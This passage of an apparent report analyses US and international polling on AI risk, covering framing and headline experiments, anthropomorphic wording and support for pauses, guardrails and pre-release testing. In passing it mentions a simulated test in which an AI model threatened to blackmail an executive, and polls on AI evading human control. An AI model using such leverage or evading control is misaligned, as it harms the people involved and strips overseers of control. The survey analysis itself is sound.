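| Risks of AI are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53 | 29 | 24 |

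The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and the last from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, which also reports 45% for independents. Those two rows may differ partly because they count different answers. YouGov's "very serious" includes only people with a strong view, while someone mildly uneasy about AI can tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Democrats and Republicans could therefore be equally likely to have some concern, even if Democrats feel it more strongly. Pew's figures also date from June 2025, and the parties may have moved apart since then.

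Differences within one survey are easier to interpret than differences between surveys. YouGov's survey on technology in general found large majorities of both parties concerned about misinformation and personal privacy, but a nine-point gap between the parties in concern about the end of the human race. In the Clearer Thinking study, political views were not clearly related to overall concern, but conservatives were less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16).

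The result for inequality is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for discrimination is less certain, because Travis M. compared 16 harms with a dozen personal traits. In that many comparisons, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 0.4 times on average. With 403 people, the study could also have missed correlations smaller than about 0.1.

Travis M. sees the lack of a political divide in overall concern as a sign that the issue hadn't become partisan "Yet". That was a fair reading in October 2025, and it fits Pew's result from that June. But it no longer fits the answers about extinction, where YouGov now finds a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's national total is nearly flat, so it doesn't show that growing division.

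The national share who were more concerned than excited on Pew Research Center's general question barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats, continuing an increase from 31% in 2021, and fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans, closing a 13-point gap.

Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI but differ in whom they trust to regulate it. In another Pew survey, from March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the shares were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

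This is consistent with the factor analysis. A correlation of −0.22 means that political views explain only about 5% of the variation in concern about inequality, so people within each party can still range from generally calm to generally worried. But a difference too small to affect the first factor can still matter politically. A general question may therefore work well for comparing individuals but miss where two large groups disagree.

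### A general item among named harms

Studies rarely measure concern about AI risk in general on the same scale as concern about a set of named harms. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did so in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveying 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing and data science at one private US university. Respondents rated "general AI risks" and 11 named risks from 1 ("not concerned at all") to 5 ("very concerned").

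The general item had the lowest average, at 2.99. The named risks averaged 3.76, ranging from 3.37 for bias to 4.01 for misuse. The general item was also the lowest for men, for women and for each group of subjects, so the result is unlikely to be due to a few unusual students.

Each of the 12 items, including the general one, correlated with the total score at between 0.50 and 0.77, so students who were more worried about AI in general also tended to be more worried about the named risks. This is some of the best evidence that a general question measures something real, even though the general item understated the students' concern about the named risks by about three quarters of a point.

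One possible reason is that "general AI risks" is too vague for people to picture. Another is that students who saw it next to 11 named risks took it to mean the risks not listed. Someone who had just reported strong concern about privacy, misinformation and job loss might not have counted them again. If so, the same item might score much higher in a survey that asked it alone. The sample also differs greatly from the general public, so the gap may be larger or smaller among other people.

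Yu and colleagues then described ten uses of AI without naming any danger and asked how risky each one was. These ratings were even lower than those for the named risks. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored 3.14. The rating for job displacement was 3.69, compared with 2.82 when the students considered automation in manufacturing. Only the drop for bias, from 3.37 to 3.10 for a platform that ranks job applicants, was small enough to be due to chance.

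The ten scenarios averaged 2.98, almost exactly the same as the general item. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be because students asked about AI in general thought of ordinary products instead of the dangers on the list. Second Raven's interviews are consistent with this explanation, since most interviewees had judged AI by everyday uses such as finding information.

Yu and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a failure to recognise known risks in practice. That may be true of some students, but the scenarios and the named risks measure different things. Concern about psychological harm fell the most, from 3.63 to 2.38, when the example was an assistant that manages people's tasks and routines. A student can believe, without contradiction, that AI could damage people's minds and that this assistant probably won't.

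## Do descriptions, headlines and word choice change the answers?

Yu and colleagues changed the question when they asked students about a smart-home assistant instead of privacy risks. Experimenters can also keep the question the same and have people read something first, such as a news story about AI going wrong. People often call both methods tests of "framing", but they measure different things. If two versions of a question get different answers, a published figure depends partly on the pollster's phrasing, even if nobody's opinion has changed. When reading a text changes people's answers to the same question, that is evidence of how news coverage can affect readers, but it doesn't show that the question is bad.

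Definitions fall somewhere in between, because respondents read them as text while pollsters treat them as part of the question. In *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe told all their American respondents that AI can work "without explicit human instructions" before asking whether they supported developing it. They also listed five uses of AI, drawn at random from 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. The longer descriptions of harms that Clearer Thinking tested are similar, and they had no clear effect.

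### Changing the question

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) also tested whether the name of the technology changed people's answers. They randomly gave each of 2,000 Americans one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. The term made a statistically significant difference for every application except social robots. The difference was largest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search.

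People asked about "automation" ticked about one more application than people asked about "AI", and people asked about "robotics" ticked about half an application fewer. These figures adjust for how long each person took, because inattentive people skipped obvious answers. The terms clearly bring different machines to mind, but the question was about where people think the technology is used, so the differences don't show that wording changes how worried people are.

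Zhang and Dafoe came closer to testing attitudes in the same survey when they asked whether the technology should be "carefully managed", randomly varying whether the statement was about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 points lower for "robots". Chance could easily explain these differences. The test was weak, though, because hardly anyone opposes careful management. More than nine in ten Americans with an opinion agreed with the statement, which left little room for any wording to raise agreement.

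Zhang and Dafoe also varied the time frame when they asked whether AI would create or eliminate more jobs, giving some people no time frame and others 10, 20 or 50 years. The group without a time frame leaned towards job loss, and the other three groups' averages differed from theirs by at most 0.15 points, again too little to rule out chance. About a quarter of each group had no opinion. Time frames probably matter more for a question about extinction, because a longer period can only raise the chance that it has happened, whereas AI could eliminate jobs early on and create them later.

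YouGov tested the effect of adding arguments in its second poll of April 2023. It divided respondents into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among people who saw no argument, 61% among those who saw an argument for the pause, and 60% among those who saw arguments on both sides. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. With 1,000 people split three ways, however, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

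$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{333}}\approx 0.07$$

or about seven points. The poll could have missed an effect of five points, which would be large enough to change a headline.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI risk kept the questions the same and varied what people read before answering. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested critics' common complaint that warnings of human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. If the critics are right, people who have just read about a catastrophe should take present harms less seriously.

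Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology but weren't probability samples.

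Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while the fourth group read nothing. The researchers adapted the headlines from real ones, using ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

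Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. "Likelihood" covered whether the outcome would happen within ten years, and "impact" covered how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability, the second measured likelihood and impact, and the third measured all three.

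The table compares people who read the catastrophic headlines with people who read none. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
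|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
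| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. This is a modest change, but it came from reading five headlines. The size of the effect may depend on the answer scale. In June, the change was about 6% of the range of the five-point scale (0.25 out of 4) and about 3% of that of the ten-point scale (0.31 out of 9), although chance could account for the difference.

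The capability ratings showed no sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms. If anything, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, and in February this increase was nearly two thirds as large as the increase for catastrophe. Worry about one danger seems to spread to others, which is consistent with the correlations between harms in the Clearer Thinking study. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis did place catastrophic and immediate risks in different factors, but separate factors can still be correlated.

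The one result that suggests distraction is the fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is so close to the threshold that it would be a mistake to treat the result as nothing. The June experiment, which was larger, found a small rise instead. The published p-values suggest that the two estimates are about equally precise, so a simple average is a reasonable way to combine them:

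$$\frac{-0.42+0.11}{2}\approx -0.16$$

with a margin of about 0.2 either way. Reading about catastrophe might therefore lower the perceived impact of present harms by a third of a point on a ten-point scale, or not at all. The May and June results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. The May sample was half British, and participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, while those in June rated them all. Either could be the reason.

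Participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe and thought AI more capable of causing them, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents "are much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond these questions, which didn't ask how worried people were. People who think one harm is more likely than another and just as serious probably worry about it more, but the polls on extinction show that people's worry doesn't always match how likely they think a harm is.

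### What a few headlines can't show

Hoes and Gilardi measured answers right after people had read the headlines, so their results can't show whether the change lasts until the next day, or what happens to someone who reads such stories every week for years. The effect might build up, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

A more basic problem is that the experiment only added to what people read. On a real front page, a story about superintelligent machines may replace one about a biased hiring program, so readers never see the latter. An experiment like this could find no distraction in any individual reader even if stories about one subject had displaced another from the news as a whole.

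The same applies to governments and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics of extinction warnings are often worried about these effects, so the experiments address only part of their complaint.

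The experiments are also from the first half of 2024. By September 2026, warnings from the heads of AI companies were widely reported, so a group shown no headlines would probably have seen many such warnings already. The same five headlines might make less difference today.

### Whole articles for and against AI

Longer texts can have larger effects. In a US experiment in May 2024, everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some people also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only the definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, the positive article promised teaching tailored to each pupil, and the negative one warned that students might no longer learn to write. The sample came from an online panel that matched the US population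 on traits such as age, education and race.

Everyone then answered the same questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer compared with the control group.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
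| Is it important for the government to regulate AI? | No significant effect | +0.21 |

The risks article had two to three times as much effect as the benefits article. The risks article also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22 points and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI applications. The benefits article changed neither view. The published figures for support for developing AI (+0.24 and −0.67) are the same as those for benefits and risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

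Both articles changed answers to the general question less than the average for the five areas. This isn't surprising, because the questions about those areas covered much the same ground as the articles, and some people may have repeated what they had just read. The effect on the general question is more impressive, because people had to weigh everything they knew about AI to answer it.

The comparison with the control group has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. That may be why 1,330 people remained in the control group, compared with 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. The people left in the article groups may therefore be more patient on average, and patient people could already have different views of AI.

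Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, because the same rule applied to both groups of readers. The groups' average answers on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks differed by 0.91 points. That is still a large difference, but it can't show that the risks article had a larger effect than the benefits article, because that finding depends on the control group.

Earlier research found much smaller effects with shorter texts. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, compared a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and improve lives with one saying that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures, including menacing images of AI from films, had no effect.

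The two experiments differed in date, sample and outcome as well as text length, so they don't establish that 400 words persuade people and one sentence doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested short and long versions of the same case for or against AI in one sample. An article also makes several arguments at once, so the 2024 experiment can't show whether people reacted to job losses, surveillance or the overall tone.

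All of these texts were one-sided, but people outside an experiment usually hear both sides. Campaigners use similar methods to test their messages, but their aim is to find effective wording. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research of this kind with 8,255 people.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

Some critics think everyday language about AI misleads people even when the facts are right. Saying a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" might make it seem more capable than it is, and perhaps more likely to escape control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, researchers tested this by rewriting published articles about AI. One version states that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them".

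The researchers recruited Americans without a computing background through Prolific between January and May 2026, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 337 read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 381 read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. About half of each group read descriptions that made the system sound human-like, and the rest read neutral ones. The other 97 people read three alarming articles about AI, one of which described a simulated test in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

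Everyone answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. For the questions on loss of control, they agreed or disagreed with statements, such as one that once AI systems become advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, and can show when the data are too weak to decide.

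When recommendation systems and language models were analysed together, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control and AI's overall impact on society. When they were analysed separately, the evidence on loss of control still favoured no effect for recommendation systems but was inconclusive for language models. The language model result matters more, because few people are likely to have feared losing control of a recommendation system.

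The alarming articles made people's views of AI's impact on society more negative. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, which leaves no real doubt, and the question was the same before and after. The Bayes factor for a loss of confidence in safety testing was about 37, but this result is less secure. The questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later ones may simply have led to gloomier answers.

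The experiment was inconclusive about whether reading alarming articles, such as about AI blackmailing someone, makes people more worried about losing control of AI. It had only 97 readers and used different statements before and after, so it could easily have missed a real change and doesn't show that the articles had no effect on this worry.

The researchers suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they left the original wording of the alarming articles unchanged, including human-like phrases. Testing a version of those articles in neutral language would have separated the effects of content and style. Style may also matter more for other outcomes. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in an article raised trust in AI as a source of scientific information.

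### A use of AI with or without its failure

Pollsters can also describe a situation and ask what might happen. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested whether people need to hear about a failure before they can think of the harm. In August and September 2025 they recruited 960 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Half read only how someone used it, such as asking for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. The other half also read what went wrong, which in this example was that the recipe included a cereal containing nuts.

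People who had read only about how the AI would be used described something that could go wrong and then a possible consequence, while those who had read about the failure began with the consequence. The two groups thought of similar risks. In the recipe scenario, people thought of bodily injury. In a scenario about a trivia quiz, both groups often mentioned the spread of false beliefs, but those who had read only about the use also mentioned wasted time, while those who had read about the failure mentioned a loss of trust.

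This suggests that people can think of the harm from the use alone, at least when the question asks what could go wrong. The students in Yu and colleagues' survey who rated everyday uses as fairly low risk may have been able to think of the dangers, but the question didn't prompt them to.

The comparison is rough because only 20 people read each version of the 24 scenarios, which had two versions each, and Li and colleagues compared the themes of written answers without testing the differences statistically. They also had to replace all 20 participants for one scenario because the original ones had seen the wrong text. The likelihood ratings don't make the comparison more reliable, since half the sample rated a failure they had thought of themselves and half rated one that the researchers supplied.

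The scenarios had a clearer effect on which harms people mentioned. When participants explained their opinion of AI's general impact before reading a scenario, about 13% mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking, while 43% mentioned only good things. After reading a scenario, people also raised physical injury, financial loss and punishment for using AI where it wasn't allowed. A pollster who uses a recipe chatbot as an example of AI will therefore hear about different harms from one who uses homework.

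Few people mentioned malicious use. Li and colleagues point out that most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves doing harm. A survey about misuse should probably describe someone else using the AI. The sample was also unusual, because 93% had used generative AI and most users had a good opinion of it.

### When AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

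Changes in everyday language can alter what a survey question means even when its wording stays the same. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that this is now the preferred term in official documents and communications. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

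Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Someone asked about the dangers of superintelligence may now think of that, or of the chatbot on a government website. Clearer Thinking's item on superintelligence might therefore get a different result today, even with the same wording.

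No pollster appears to have published a test of the new name. The closest evidence is a survey from February 2026, before the order, in which Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one person in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Repeating the question with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" for half the sample would show whether the new name makes more people think of robots.

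In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the same 2,000 people rated their support for developing AI and for developing "high-level machine intelligence", and support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. People who supported one tended to support the other, with a correlation of 0.61. But high-level machine intelligence is a more advanced technology than AI in general, so the gap can't show how a new label changes opinions of the same thing.

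A general question that uses the new name, "super intelligence", should produce more alarm if people take the term in its older sense. But if they get used to hearing it for ordinary software, questions about machines that surpass humans may start to produce less alarm.

The name could also become partisan. Giella reports that Trump has called people who don't use it "the enemy", so the word alone may make some Democrats dislike a question and some Republicans like it. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, so people currently hear both terms. A pollster who changed terms now couldn't tell a shift in opinion from a reaction to the word unless part of the sample still got the old one.

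### Tested and untested wording

Studies have shown that reading about the dangers of AI changes people's answers, at least within one sitting. Changing the term for the technology alters which machines people think it covers, and changing the example alters which harms they mention. There is much less evidence that rewording a question changes how worried people are. The tests by Zhang and Dafoe and by YouGov found no clear effect, but they concerned careful management, jobs and a pause in development, and none measured worry about a danger.

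The wording differences that matter most for the published polls seem to be untested. No one appears to have randomly split one sample between Quinnipiac's and YouGov's questions about human extinction. Nor does anyone appear to have used a random split to compare "concerned" with "high risk", general questions that have a middle option with those that don't, or "rogue AI" with a plain description of a system that its operators can't switch off.

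## Does worry about AI risk become a priority or support for a policy?

Most Americans who worry about AI don't treat it as one of the country's main problems. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll, published on 28 May 2026, in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. The next day, the magazine The Argument began the poll of registered voters that Jain describes, in which only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

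The two results are compatible because people can rate every issue highly but can pick only a few, as with lists of harms. If every voter ranked AI as the third most important issue, 0% would name it in a poll that asks for the top two.

Even people who expect the worst from AI rarely rank it highly. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also made AI a top issue. Among voters who did and didn't expect extinction, the shares who made AI a top issue were therefore

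$$\frac{27-25}{27}\approx 7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{6-2}{73}\approx 5\%$$

Because of rounding, the first share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Across that range, about nine in ten of those who said AI would probably wipe out humanity named two other issues as more important.

People can care a good deal about their third or fourth issue, so the title of Jain's article goes too far when it says these voters "don't care". Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical while people see no effect of AI on their own lives. It's also possible that many of the voters said "likely" without having thought much about extinction before, or that they don't believe politicians can do anything about it.

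### Where AI ranks among national problems

For decades Gallup has asked Americans an open-ended question, which Gallup (2026) words as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026), a local news report. AI wasn't among these leading answers, so its share can't have been much above 8% and was probably far lower.

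Some worry about AI may be counted under the other categories. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a later poll, cites a truck driver from rural Minnesota who says his main concern about AI is losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If Gallup asked him for the country's most important problem, he might well say "jobs", which a coder would file under the economy. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, between 25% and 38% of Americans named some economic problem in each month from January to September 2026, but those figures don't show how many were thinking of AI.

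AI is also a low priority for the public outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their own country's most pressing problem.

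But rankings can change much faster than ratings. The share of Americans who named immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February 2026, whereas the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved in three years. Jain expects a similar jump for AI if a theoretical danger becomes real, and compares it to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending Roe would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. The comparison is only suggestive, because the end of Roe changed the law overnight and AI may cause harm gradually.

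Even voters who rank AI first may find it hard to vote on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of US adults trust the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% trust neither. The figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago research organisation NORC.

### Too fast, slow down or stop?

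Pollsters get very similar answers when they ask whether AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll from around 1 June, 65% said too fast, 22% about right and 1% too slow (YouGov, 2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that about six in ten registered voters said "too quickly", three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said "too slowly".

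The totals don't show how the parties differ. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from five points to 22. The two pollsters recruit people differently, which may explain some of this. But between the polls, President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would benefit, and Republican voters may have followed his lead.

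People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support a particular policy. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 offered four options for what US companies should do. 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News similarly reported that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

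Yet some polls find majority support for stopping. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two thirds favoured an immediate pause. One likely reason for the difference is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead.

A June 2026 poll shows how much support for an AI policy depends on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters compared three policies, two at a time. The first was no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal acts. The second was mandatory guardrails, such as measures to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The third was a ban on building more powerful systems until research shows they would be safe. The figures are percentages.

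| Choice offered | No regulation | Guardrails | Ban | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8 | 78 | – | 14 |
| No regulation or ban | 17 | – | 63 | 19 |
| Ban or guardrails | – | 66 | 21 | 13 |

63% of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban to guardrails. The same people answered all three questions, so at least 42% of the sample chose a ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully report the figure that favors their side.

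### What people would give up

Many policy questions mention no downside. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In September, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. AP-NORC had people rate each government priority separately. Roughly eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control and workers protected, about half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. These ratings don't show which priority people who value both human control and innovation would choose when the two conflict.

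Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour while 9% were opposed. If 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, most of them would probably see a slowdown as another benefit rather than a drawback. Mentioning higher taxes or a delayed cancer drug would be a harder test of their support.

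In other polls, respondents chose between caution and speed. The 2025 Axios Harris poll offered only two options. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, while the other 23% wanted fast development even if it led to mistakes. The options were not evenly balanced, because a delay sounds much milder than a mistake. Caution also led in a July 2023 poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), with 72% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up.

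Opponents of regulation most often cite rivalry with China, but the effect of mentioning it depends on the rest of the question. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was limited government regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. In that survey, 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% weren't sure.

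Among respondents who gave an opinion, 57% chose the cautious side in the Napolitan poll, compared with about 80% in the Fox poll. Both questions mention China, so that alone can't explain the gap. The difference may come from wording, since far more people object to "strict government regulations" than to being careful. Opinion may also have shifted in the three months between the polls.

In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* presented 14,239 people in seven countries with pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and was either national or international. The features varied at random, so this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal.

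People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points. They picked one proposal from each pair, so the average is 50% and the gap corresponds to about 56% against 44%. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Axios Harris poll (77% to 23%), partly because people could also choose a proposal for its other features. But it is about four times as large as the differences on who should be in charge and at what level.

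This experiment also gives some of the best evidence that worry about AI translates into support for policy. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation and supported regulation more, while left-right ideology made no clear difference to either. However, the researchers didn't assign people their level of worry, so something else, such as a generally cautious outlook, could explain both the worry and the policy views.

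### One question about testing AI models

The AI Policy Institute's June poll asked likely voters about government tests of AI models after a long introduction. Respondents first read that the federal government is already working with major AI companies so that its experts can test the most advanced models before release, and that the tests would look for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. They also read that supporters say the tests would catch serious risks early, while critics say the tests could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI development. After reading this, 59% supported the tests, 23% opposed them and 18% weren't sure.

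The preamble gives people most of what they need to form an opinion on the spot. Someone who had never heard of AI-assisted bioweapons would learn from it that the danger exists, experts are looking into it and companies are cooperating. The question includes an argument on each side, which makes it fairer than many, but the two sides disagree only about the remedy. The opposing argument doesn't include the claim that the danger is remote or that the tests wouldn't detect it. The 59% is therefore reasonable evidence of how people respond to this case for testing, but poor evidence of how many were already worried about bioweapons.

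Small changes in such a preamble may affect support a lot. Later in the same poll, people read about a bill in Congress that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. The opposing argument was much the same, about slower innovation and too much government control, but 71% were in favour and 13% against. Support was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans, up from 56% and 65% respectively on the earlier question.

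Oddly, a legal requirement was more popular than tests that companies have agreed to. Perhaps Democrats took "the federal government" to mean the Trump administration, since 94% of Democrats in the sample disapproved of the president. The bill's stated purpose, to keep AI from being "weaponized by bad actors", may also have raised support for the requirement. We can't tell from the poll whether either explanation is right, because everyone answered both questions in the same order.

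### Who paid for the polls

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Both therefore want public support for roughly the policies that get support in their polls. The Associated Press and NORC fund their own polls, as AP-NORC (2026) stated for a May survey. Quinnipiac University produced its AI poll with its schools of computing and business. Fox and CBS are news organisations, and CBS worked with YouGov on a May survey (CBS News, 2026). Fox and CBS aren't using these polls to lobby for a policy, but striking results give them better headlines.

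A sponsor's interest is a poor predictor of how much support a survey finds. Quinnipiac found the highest support for safety rules, at 86%, while the AI Policy Institute found 59% support for government testing when its question gave both sides. The two questions differ in wording as well as policy, and the AI Policy Institute got figures like Quinnipiac's when it left out the opposing side and asked whether people agreed with three statements. In that survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

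The third statement had two parts, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Of those surveyed, 84% agreed, but only 56% said they were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. So at least 28% agreed with the statement without being more concerned than excited. Some respondents were probably agreeing only with the part about Congress.

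Sponsors have more influence over which subjects a poll covers and which results they publicise. Readers can check published questions for biased wording, but they can't check questions that were left out.

### Everyday harms or catastrophe?

Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that campaigners for stricter AI rules should talk about everyday harms. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they are open about wanting to mobilise the public. They believe that politicians respond to public demand on issues people rank highly, and that without this demand industry lobbying will decide AI policy.

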